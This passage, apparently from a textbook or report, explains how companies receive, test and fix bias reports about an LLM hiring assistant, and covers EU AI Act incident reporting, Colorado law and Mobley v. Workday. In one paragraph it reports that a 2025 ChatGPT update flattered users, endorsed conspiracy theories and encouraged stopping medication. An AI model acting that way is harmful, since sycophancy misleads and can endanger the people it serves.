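A company that rewrites its prompts, cleans its inputs and filters its outputs will still send customers some biased answers, so it needs a way to hear about them. A report about the hiring assistant may have to pass from an applicant to the employer, then to the software company and then to the model developer. It can stall at any of these points, and the bias often harms someone other than the person who could notice it.

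### Where a complaint goes

Applicants usually see only a rejection, may not know that software assessed their CVs, and have no button for reporting bias. They can complain to the employer, but the employer may not tell the software company. Most reports will therefore probably come from recruiters, who have little reason to think about good applicants they never met.

The quickest way for a recruiter to report a biased answer is a rating button, such as a thumbs-down beside each answer. The deployer builds the button and receives the ratings, and the model developer sees them only if the deployer passes them on. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the assessment was prejudiced or just dull, so the button needs a box for an explanation. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022)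 interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in checking AI products for bias. Four of the 12 had built ways to report problems into the product itself.

A support ticket gives customers more room to explain. But support staff are used to faults such as a page that won't load, and an assistant that returns a polite assessment and a recommendation appears to be working. Staff may close the ticket unless the company has told them where to send complaints about bias.

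Model developers and independent databases also run their own reporting channels. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, seven of which appear below. They looked at the reporting forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so details may have changed.

| Channel | What it covers | Required fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Content from OpenAI's systems that breaks its policies | 6 to 9 | No |
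| OpenAI, bug bounty on Bugcrowd | Security flaws in OpenAI's systems | 4 | No |
| Anthropic, HackerOne form | Security flaws in Anthropic's systems | 5 | Yes |
| Google, AI bug bounty | Security flaws in Google's AI products | 8 or 9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Harm, or a risk of it, from any AI system | 7 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Flaws and hazards in any AI system | 6 | No |
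| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving any AI system | 9 | No |

Of the four company channels, only OpenAI's content form is clearly suited to reporting a biased answer. Bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, often exclude bias and redirect complaints about content. Even OpenAI's form works better for reporting biased content than unequal treatment. A recruiter could paste in the remark about the mother of small children, but if two candidates received courteous assessments with different recommendations, there would be no offending passage to paste.

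Many smaller AI companies have no such channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public route for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that dealt with AI flaws accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) 90% of the time, but reports of harmful output only 45% of the time. Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies concerned harmful content. Their study covers security channels, so a company without one may still accept complaints about bias through customer support.

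A few companies have paid people to look for bias. In 2021 Twitter ran a "bias bounty" on the software that cropped users' pictures. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event in August 2024 in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme judged the submissions, paid participants who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards, and decided on changes to the documentation. The event could therefore meet its own goals by improving only the documentation, which would help a deployer choose a model but wouldn't make that model fairer.

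Public databases record what went wrong so that other companies and researchers can learn from it, but they don't repair anything either. Their entries are mostly events that reached the news, so a recruiter's complaint about one "hold" would rarely qualify.

### What one person can notice

Users sometimes find problems that a company's own tests missed. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases and divided the process into four stages: someone notices a problem, tells others, tests possible explanations with them and, in the best case, gets the company to act.

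In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatically cropped preview showed only the user, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users posted long images with Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at, even after someone swapped the colours of the two men's ties. Twitter had tested the cropping software for bias before using it, but after the publicity it said it would rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

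People could detect this unequal treatment because anyone could run the test and post the result. Publicity also mattered. A similar 2019 complaint, that the same software had cropped out two women's heads but neither of the men's, attracted few participants and led to no change.

Sometimes two people happen to compare results. In another of the 15 cases, a technology entrepreneur noticed that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Such a comparison is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish the cause. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

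The hiring assistant's customers can't easily do what the Twitter users did. CVs are confidential, each employer sees only its own applicants, and no two real applicants differ only in their names. A recruiter who reads assessments one at a time could use the product for years without suspecting a gap of 12 percentage points.

Comparing outputs seems to help people find bias. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows the results of two prompts side by side. Forty-five university students used it to examine Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and submitted 164 reports, 74% of which involved comparing prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they saw that the pictures for "Indian people" were of much better quality.

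The study had no group working without the tool, so it doesn't show how many of these problems the students would have found anyway. The researchers had also told the students to look for bias and shown them examples. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags the students used for affected groups, so a company that relied on such reports might hear little about disability or age.

The software company could add a similar feature to the hiring assistant. A "compare" button could rerun an assessment with a different name on the CV and show the recruiter both assessments. A single pair could differ by chance, and a recruiter who saw no difference might feel falsely reassured. The feature would be more useful if it also sent each result to the software company, which could analyse thousands of them together.

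### Combining reports

The software company receives complaints from all its customers, so it may see a pattern that no single employer can. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that companies should collect reports for this purpose and decide in advance what pattern would make them act. One bad experience may mean little, but many similar ones suggest a fault in the system. Their example is a hospital that collects clinicians' reports about software that writes up medical appointments. If the reports show repeated errors with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its clinicians and inform the supplier. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

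Suppose the software company receives 12 complaints in three months about unexplained holds. Eight concern applicants from group B, who make up 30% of all applicants. If each complaint were equally likely to concern any applicant, the chance of eight or more from group B would be

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 12, ≈ 0.009,

or about 1%. That justifies a proper test, but it doesn't prove bias. Recruiters at one employer may have discussed the problem and looked for more cases, or some groups' applicants may be readier to complain.

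A normal-looking set of complaints would be even weaker evidence of fairness. In the earlier paired test, the assistant failed to recommend 52% of group B's CVs and 40% of group A's. At those rates, group B would account for about 36% of the applicants it didn't recommend, instead of 30%. Twelve complaints are too few to reveal a difference that small, even if all of those applicants were equally likely to prompt a complaint.

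Counting votes can also hide the problem. If 39 recruiters consider an assessment fair and one explains why it isn't, that one may have recognised something the others lack the experience to see. The practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed said such outliers were often the most valuable reports. In the WeAudit study, 84 other people checked the students' reports, and on average about 80% of the checkers understood why the reporter saw harm. But in a few cases the researchers understood a report and most checkers didn't, possibly because few checkers belonged to the reporter's group.

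Practitioners also described pressures that have little to do with a report's merits. All 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade colleagues. A product manager told one practitioner, who had only "a complex story", that raising it was "distracting and counterproductive". Eight said that companies in practice put some users' complaints ahead of others'. The software company may answer a complaint from the largest employer first, even if a small employer's applicants are suffering more.

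Language models can help sort the reports, but people may trust them too much. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people test a shopping assistant, with and without AI agents that suggested tests, flagged failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the testers often accepted the agents' judgements and drafts with few changes. If the software company lets a model discard complaints that look unfounded, someone should regularly read a sample of them.

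### Sharing reports between companies

A bias in a foundation model can affect every product built on it, but a report sent to one deployer usually reaches only that deployer. In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*: a standard report for flaws in AI systems, reporting programmes that cover more than security flaws and protect researchers from legal action, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected.

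In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report it receives to the relevant developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and after a delay to the public. The legal protection, called a safe harbour, would be a company's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. Terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a paired test sends thousands of automated requests. An outside researcher who tested the hiring assistant in good faith but without permission could therefore break the software company's terms.

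The main development since then is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that Longpre and colleagues published in June 2026. They designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including bias. The person reporting fills in as few as six fields and can download the report or send it to several developers and databases at once. Reports follow a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

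FLARE-AI puts much of the proposed routing into practice, although it is a tool rather than a central body that follows up each report. Some of the organisations involved have promised to connect their systems to it. Its effect is still unknown, because Longpre and colleagues leave reporting rates and processing times to future research. They still describe legal protection for researchers as essential, and they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

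The form isn't yet suited to reporting inherited bias. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the form to flaws that spread through fine-tuning, API connections or shared training data. For now, a deployer that finds a bias in a foundation model can notify the developer, but other companies building on the same model may never find out.

### What a useful report contains

A useful report lets someone else see the problem and test for it. Longpre and Appel's standard report includes the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For faulty outputs, they recommend adding how often the fault occurs. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they also need the model version, how the customer accessed it and the location, since laws differ between places. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name.

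In interviews for WeAudit, practitioners wanted to know what the user saw, why it seemed harmful and to whom. The tool's form also lets users describe what the output would look like if the problem were fixed. Their answers can show what bothered them, even if nobody adopts the suggested fix.

The table applies these points to the hiring assistant.

| Information | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
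| What happened | Two payroll applicants with similar experience got different recommendations | Recruiter |
| Why it may be unfair, and to whom | Their names suggest different ethnic groups | Recruiter |
| What a fair result would look like | The same recommendation for both | Recruiter |
| Urgency | Interviews are on Thursday and neither applicant has had a reply | Recruiter |
| Exact input and output | Both CVs, the advertisement, the question and both assessments | The product, automatically |
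| Technical details | Time, country, model version, system prompt, retrieved documents, filter result | The product, automatically |
| How often it happens | Results of repeated runs and paired tests | Software company |
| Where else it may happen | Other employers that use the same feature | Software company |

Each extra field in a report makes it easier to act on, but makes customers less likely to submit it. The software company can avoid much of this trade-off by having the product attach the technical details. A recruiter would then only have to answer a few questions, and wouldn't need to know what a system prompt is.

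Reports about hiring contain personal data, so the software company shouldn't forward real CVs to the model developer or a public database. If it can reproduce the problem with invented CVs, it can send those instead.

### Testing the complaint

If the recruiter in the table sends this report, the software company first needs to save the evidence, because logs may expire and the documents or the model may change. The evidence includes the settings, the filter's decision and everything the company sent to the model. The saved copy contains two people's CVs, so only the staff investigating the complaint should have access to it.

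Before Thursday's interviews, a person at the employer should also read both CVs without relying on the assistant's recommendations. That takes a few minutes and could prevent the harm, whatever the investigation later finds.

Next the company sends both saved requests to the model again, 20 times each. If the assistant holds one applicant 13 times and the other six times, the original difference probably wasn't a fluke. But the CVs differ in more than the names, so the company should swap the names and repeat the runs. If the assistant still holds the same name more often, the name affects the result for these CVs. If it still holds the same CV more often, the CV's content is a more likely cause. If the original difference doesn't recur, the model may have changed since Monday, so the company can't conclude that the recruiter was wrong.

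Two CVs say little about the whole product, so the company tries 20 matched pairs. The two copies get the same recommendation in 16 of them. In three pairs, the assistant recommends only the copy with group A's name, and in one pair only the copy with group B's name. With so few split pairs, the company should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using the χ² formula:

p = 2 × P(3 or more of 4 favour the same group A) = 2 × (4 + 1) / 16 = 0.625.

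A fair assistant would produce a split at least this uneven 62.5% of the time. The test was too small to justify telling the recruiter that the company had found no bias. With four split pairs, even a four-to-none result would give p = 0.125. The gap in this sample is 10 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −9 to 29 points.

In the earlier test of 1,000 pairs, 17% favoured group A and 5% favoured group B. At those rates, 20 pairs would include an average of 3.4 favouring A and one favouring B, which is almost exactly what the company found. The small test could be misleading because a test of 20 pairs would detect a bias that large only about 5% of the time.

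So the company runs 300 pairs. This time 51 favour group A and 15 favour group B, a gap of 12 points, and McNemar's test gives

χ² = (51 − 15)² / 66 ≈ 19.6,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The layer-by-layer test described earlier then traces most of the gap to the employer's notes on its successful staff.

### Blocking the symptom or repairing the cause

While it looks for the cause, the company can limit harm by hiding the assistant's recommendations from this employer and showing only factual summaries of the CVs. Recruiters would have more to read, but the known gap in recommendations would stop affecting applicants. The summaries could still be biased, so the company should test them separately.

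A temporary fix for a reported bias can become permanent. In one case that Shen and colleagues list, the programmer Jacky Alciné found in 2015 that Google Photos had labelled pictures of Black friends as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. When *Wired* tested the app in 2018 with thousands of animal pictures, searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing. *The New York Times* found the gorilla label still blocked in 2023.

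The block prevented the app from repeating that insult and caused little inconvenience, since few people need to search their albums for gorillas. Google said the label's benefit didn't outweigh the risk of harm. But blocking a label doesn't improve the software's ability to distinguish people from animals. If the software still recognised darker-skinned people less reliably, it could give them other wrong labels that nobody had thought to block. Users also couldn't tell whether Google had fixed the fault, because the block hid the output that would reveal it.

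The hiring company could make the same mistake if it only blocked remarks about applicants' children. Customers might stop complaining while the assistant still gave mothers lower ratings. The company therefore needs to repeat the paired test instead of treating fewer complaints as success.

In this case, the company can fix the cause by removing the staff notes and giving the assistant the job's actual requirements. It should test the fix on 300 new pairs as well as the CVs from the complaint, because a change that works on the old pairs may fail on others. Practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues also wanted findings they could reproduce after a fix, to check that it had worked.

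Suppose 14 of the new pairs favour group A and 11 favour group B. The gap is now 1 point, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 4 points. The repair has clearly helped, though a small bias could remain. The company should also check that the assistant hasn't started rejecting nearly everyone, that the change hasn't harmed another group, and that other employers haven't uploaded similar notes.

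If the gap had appeared with the bare model, the software company could only have worked around it and reported it to the developer. That report should include the invented pairs, the prompt, the settings, the model version and the counts, because a single pair of polite answers would give the developer little to investigate. The software company should change its own product while it waits for a reply.

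### Past decisions and the reply

Correcting the assistant doesn't help applicants it has already assessed. Suppose the employer added the staff notes three months ago and has since screened 1,000 people, 700 from group A and 300 from group B. At the rates in the earlier test, the assistant did not recommend 280 people from group A and 156 from group B. If group B should have been recommended at the same rate as group A, about 36 people in group B lost a recommendation because of the bias.

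Nobody can tell from the totals which 36 they were. The employer could have a recruiter reread the CVs of all 436 people who weren't recommended, which would take about 36 hours at five minutes each. Because the review would cover both groups, the employer wouldn't need to know anyone's ethnicity. The recruiter shouldn't see the assistant's original recommendation.

Running the 436 CVs through the repaired assistant would be faster, and the recruiter could start with those whose recommendation changed. But the assistant's answers vary between runs, so some applicants would move up by chance and some who deserved to move up would not. If the job is already filled, the employer could offer a wrongly rejected applicant an interview for the next vacancy. The next section covers what else the law may require, including when a company must report an incident to the authorities.

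The company should tell the recruiter who complained that it found a 12-point gap in 300 test pairs, traced most of it to the staff notes and removed them. It should add that a new test found a 1-point gap but couldn't rule out one of about 4 points. It should also tell the employer which past decisions to review. If the company had stopped testing after 20 pairs, the only accurate reply would have been that it didn't yet know.

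### How long this takes

Companies can act quickly on a fault that many people see. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected nearly everyone and produced striking posts, whereas many serious faults affect a small group and attract little attention. Biased hiring recommendations are more like these less visible faults.

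Reports from researchers don't always lead to fixes. Piao and colleagues cite a team that told several companies about a weakness in their language software, received little response, and found that most hadn't fixed it at the time. They also note that people who report security flaws often complain of slow replies and little feedback. There seem to be no reliable figures on how long companies take to resolve bias reports or how often those reports lead to a fix.

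Buyers can ask for these figures before they sign a contract. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which the American civil liberties organisation sends to companies that want to sell it AI software, covers much of what an employer would need to know about the hiring assistant. Vendors have to provide:

- copies of any bias evaluations, with the data and measures used
- who carried out each evaluation, and whether they had financial ties to the vendor
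- which characteristics it covered, including combinations such as race and sex
- when it took place, and what the vendor changed as a result
- whether the customer can request further bias tests, and how long they take
- what filters the product uses on prompts and outputs
- whether the product keeps logs that the customer can export for an audit.

The question about changes is especially useful because a vendor can publish the results of its bias test without changing the product. The dates help a buyer judge whether the results still apply to the current model.

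The questionnaire covers requests for new tests but not complaints. An employer could add questions about who investigates a report of bias, how soon a person will reply, whether the vendor will tell its other customers about a confirmed fault, and whether it will help review past decisions. It could also ask how many such reports the vendor received last year and how many led to a change in the product.

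## What the law requires and who answers for inherited bias

Suppose the software company has confirmed that its hiring assistant recommends group B's CVs 12 percentage points less often than group A's. It has told the employer and must now decide whether it also has to tell the authorities. In the European Union, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could cover this case, but it may not bind the company yet. In the United States, Colorado repealed a similar duty before it took effect, so the company has more reason to worry about a lawsuit from rejected applicants than about a duty to report.

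### When discrimination is a "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Three are death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. The other is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". EU law forbids discrimination in recruitment on grounds such as sex and ethnic origin, so a biased hiring assistant can cause this last kind of harm.

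The wording sets no minimum, so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection might be enough to require a report. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require companies to report only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

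On that view, a single remark about the mother of small children would probably not be reportable. The 12-point gap is harder to classify. The assistant doesn't exclude group B, since it recommends 48% of that group's CVs, and the draft gives no figure for "large scale". But in the earlier example, about 36 people at one employer missed out on a recommendation because of the gap. The same fault at 50 employers of that size would affect about 1,800 people.

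The definition would still apply to the software company even though a recruiter makes the final decision. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, so that the employer considers only the rest. The draft excludes harm caused by wrong and unexpected use, but if the product invites employers to upload notes on their successful staff, the company would struggle to call those notes unexpected.

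### Who reports to whom

Article 73 requires the provider of the high-risk system, here the software company, to report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, in each EU country where it occurred. The company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

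| Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident, including discrimination | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A company that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first, which is useful because unequal treatment takes time to confirm. The Act doesn't specify how much evidence makes a company "aware", but the earlier result from 300 pairs of CVs would probably be enough, even before anyone had traced the gap to the staff notes.

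The two-day limit applies to a widespread infringement, which is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based. Breaches with common features also qualify if one company commits them in at least three member states at the same time. Under the Commission's draft, the event must also be a serious incident.

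Suppose the software company is in Germany and sells to employers in France and Spain. If the bias comes from the foundation model or the system prompt, it probably affects applicants in both countries, and the two-day limit could apply. If it comes from one French employer's notes, the 15-day limit is more likely to apply. The company may therefore not know its deadline until it knows the cause, so it is safer to send an incomplete report within two days. Discrimination may not count as harming "collective interests" in this sense, because the draft's examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions.

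After reporting, the company has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as possible alterations. Deleting the staff notes, the right repair in the earlier example, could therefore be a breach if the company did it before informing the authorities. The company should also keep a copy of the notes. It is less able to preserve the foundation model, which the developer can update or retire in the meantime.

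The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. If its investigation stalls because it can't get information about the foundation model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply any information it considers relevant. Model developers must keep technical documentation that covers, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data. The regulator might therefore learn something about the origin of an inherited bias that the software company could not.

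Under the 2026 amendments, a company that makes both the model and the product, such as a model developer selling its own hiring assistant, would usually report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, must also separately report serious incidents involving those models to the AI Office.

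### What the employer has to do

Article 26 covers the deployer in the Act's sense, which is the employer. Several of its duties bear on bias:

- Employers must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- They must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- They must monitor the system in line with its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider.
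- They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- They must tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is helping to make decisions about them.

The rule on input data would cover the staff notes, since notes that describe mostly men from two universities are hardly representative. The monitoring duty may be weaker than it looks, because employers monitor according to the software company's instructions. If those don't tell employers to compare results between groups, an employer might comply by reading assessments one at a time and never detect the gap. Article 72 also requires the software company to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and waiting for complaints through the voluntary channels described earlier would not satisfy that duty.

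If an employer has reason to think that the assistant endangers fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the assistant and inform the regulator and either the provider or the distributor. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the regulator.

The reporting duty in Article 73 passes to the employer if it can't reach the provider. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, and treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. An employer that contacts the provider on Friday evening could therefore become responsible for the full report on Saturday evening because the provider's support desk is closed for the weekend.

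### What applies now

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. The Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, but this year's amendments postponed the first three sections of its chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the employer's duties under Article 26. Those sections will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

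The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by that update.

It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. It belongs to a different chapter, which the amendments didn't postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying those systems don't apply until December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons included incident reporting among the high-risk rules when it described the planned delay.

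Article 111(2) also favours the software company. Under it, the Act covers most high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring assistant already on sale therefore probably has no binding reporting duty today, and might have none after December 2027 either. But replacing the foundation model could count as a significant change, and companies regularly have to do this because their model is retired. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

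The Commission's guidance doesn't appear to be final, so the "large scale" test and the 24-hour periods could still change. The Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that the Commission later planned to finish the guidance during 2026.

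None of this postpones the ban on discrimination itself, so a rejected applicant in the EU can already bring a claim under equality law. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. A 12-point gap in a paired test might be such a fact.

### Colorado's old law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, would have gone further than any other US state law on bias in automated decisions. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as employment and lending. A deployer that discovered such discrimination would have had 90 days to report it to the state's attorney general. The legislature delayed the act to June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect.

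Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law in May 2026 and is due to apply from January 2027. Instead of reports to the attorney general, it requires telling applicants that AI played a part in a decision, giving them an explanation and letting them have a person review the decision.

These rights are more useful against biased content than against unequal treatment. A reviewer who saw the remark about the mother of small children could disregard it. But an applicant whose explanation cites limited management experience can't tell that the assistant overlooked the same weakness in someone else. The reviewer can't tell either without comparing many cases.

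The old law might not have exposed the gap, because a deployer had to report discrimination only after discovering it, and one that never ran a paired test might have had nothing to report. The law did require yearly impact assessments, which would have given companies a reason to look for discrimination. Under the new approach, the attorney general is less likely to hear of a pattern that spans several employers.

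SB 26-189 also divides fault between developer and deployer when someone brings a discrimination claim, so results from the layer-by-layer test described earlier could become evidence. If most of the gap appears only once the employer's documents are added, the developer has a good argument that the fault lies elsewhere. If the gap is already present in the bare model, the employer has that argument instead.

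### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on a software vendor's responsibility for biased hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Other applicants have since joined him.

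The main claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient job-related reason, whether or not anyone intended that effect. This resembles unequal treatment, so the applicants need evidence about results, not a prejudiced statement.

In July 2024 the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers. This theory covered claims under the federal laws against employment discrimination based on race, age and disability, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US employment regulator, had filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable.

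Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court ruled as it did because employers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided. Another vendor whose product only summarises CVs might therefore face a weaker claim than one whose product recommends whom to reject.

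Two rulings in 2026 dealt with additions to the complaint. *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in March the court let disparate impact claims continue and gave the applicants another chance to amend some of their California and disability claims. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing described the order's effect as "not much, carry on".

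The order of June 22, 2026 was more important. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe three results:

- **California law.** The applicants can pursue claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. This holds even for applicants who live in other states.
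- **Indirect clues.** One applicant can argue that hiring software may detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them.
- **Late additions.** The judge removed one applicant's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that treated Workday as an employer in its own right. The applicants had not had permission to add either, so this didn't settle whether the claims were sound.

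The judge rejected Workday's argument that its liability under the California act must depend on its customers' liability. A vendor that carries out regulated hiring activities for an employer answers directly for its own conduct, so applicants may not need to show first that a particular employer broke the law. Employers also remain subject to discrimination law.

All of this concerns what the applicants may try to prove. Duane Morris, the law firm where Maatman and colleagues work, points out that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

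The complaint also concerns tools that Workday allegedly designed and controls itself, rather than a foundation model bought from another company. Workday's position is closest to that of the company selling the hiring assistant, and the rulings leave open whether the maker of an underlying model could be liable. The agency argument would probably be harder to use against that maker, because an employer hands its screening to the software company, while the model's maker may not know that any screening is taking place.

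Federal enforcement has moved in the other direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The order didn't change the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still sue on their own, but they can expect less help from the EEOC than Mobley received in 2024.

### Whether a guardrail or an assurance should count

Suppose rejected applicants prove the 12-point gap. The software company replies that it had installed an output filter, instructed the model not to discriminate and chosen a model whose developer had described it as fair. The employer replies that the software company had promised an unbiased product. Whether these replies should reduce what either company owes depends partly on the legal standard. If the law requires only reasonable care, a company's efforts count even when they fail. If liability depends on results,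 as it mostly does under disparate impact law, a guardrail helps only as far as it narrows the gap.

One argument for reducing the software company's responsibility is that it can't change the model's training, while the developer can correct a fault for every customer at once. Holding hundreds of deployers liable for the same inherited bias could leave that bias in the model itself.

But downstream companies control more than this suggests. They choose the model, the task, the instructions and the documents, and they decide how much weight a recommendation carries. These choices can matter a great deal, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added employer details to the prompt. The argument from control is therefore strongest when the gap appears with the bare model, other models share it, and the company has removed what it can from its own layers. Even then, the company could stop using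 the assistant to recommend rejections.

Differences in knowledge also partly support each side. The developer knows how it trained the model, while a small employer may have no one who could audit it. If employers couldn't rely on anything their suppliers told them, each would have to repeat the same tests. But a developer can't test prompts and documents it never sees. Its assurance is good evidence about the product only if it covers the same model version, a similar task and the groups who apply. The software company can check whatever the assurance doesn't cover with a few hundred pairs of CVs.

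In 2023, the EEOC advised that an employer could be liable for a tool's disparate impact even if the vendor had wrongly said there was none. The agency took this guidance off its website in January 2025, but the underlying statute is the same.

Another argument against any reduction is that those who benefit from the assistant should pay for the harm it causes. The employer saves recruiters' time and the software company earns fees, but applicants choose neither the assistant nor its model. If both companies escape liability, the applicants bear the whole loss. But the model's developer profits too, which supports making it contribute. Heavy liability might also drive employers back to unaided human screening, which can be biased too, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment showed.

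Incentives are perhaps the best reason to give companies some legal credit for guardrails. A company that gains nothing from a safeguard has less reason to pay for one, and a company that tests for bias creates records that applicants can use against it in court. Some protection for companies that test their products and promptly fix the bias they find could encourage them to do both. But merely installing a guardrail shouldn't earn credit, because a content filter can work as advertised and leave the 12-point gap unchanged, and an instruction to be fair can widen it. Credit should depend on paired tests run before and after the guardrail is added.

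The law could also separate applicants' compensation from the question of how the companies share the cost. Applicants would claim against the employer or the software company without having to trace the bias through a model they can't inspect. The companies would then divide the cost according to their contracts and their share of the fault, taking into account any assurances given and any measurements of how well the guardrails worked. But the employer may pay first and recover little, particularly if it is small and its contract limits what the supplier owes.
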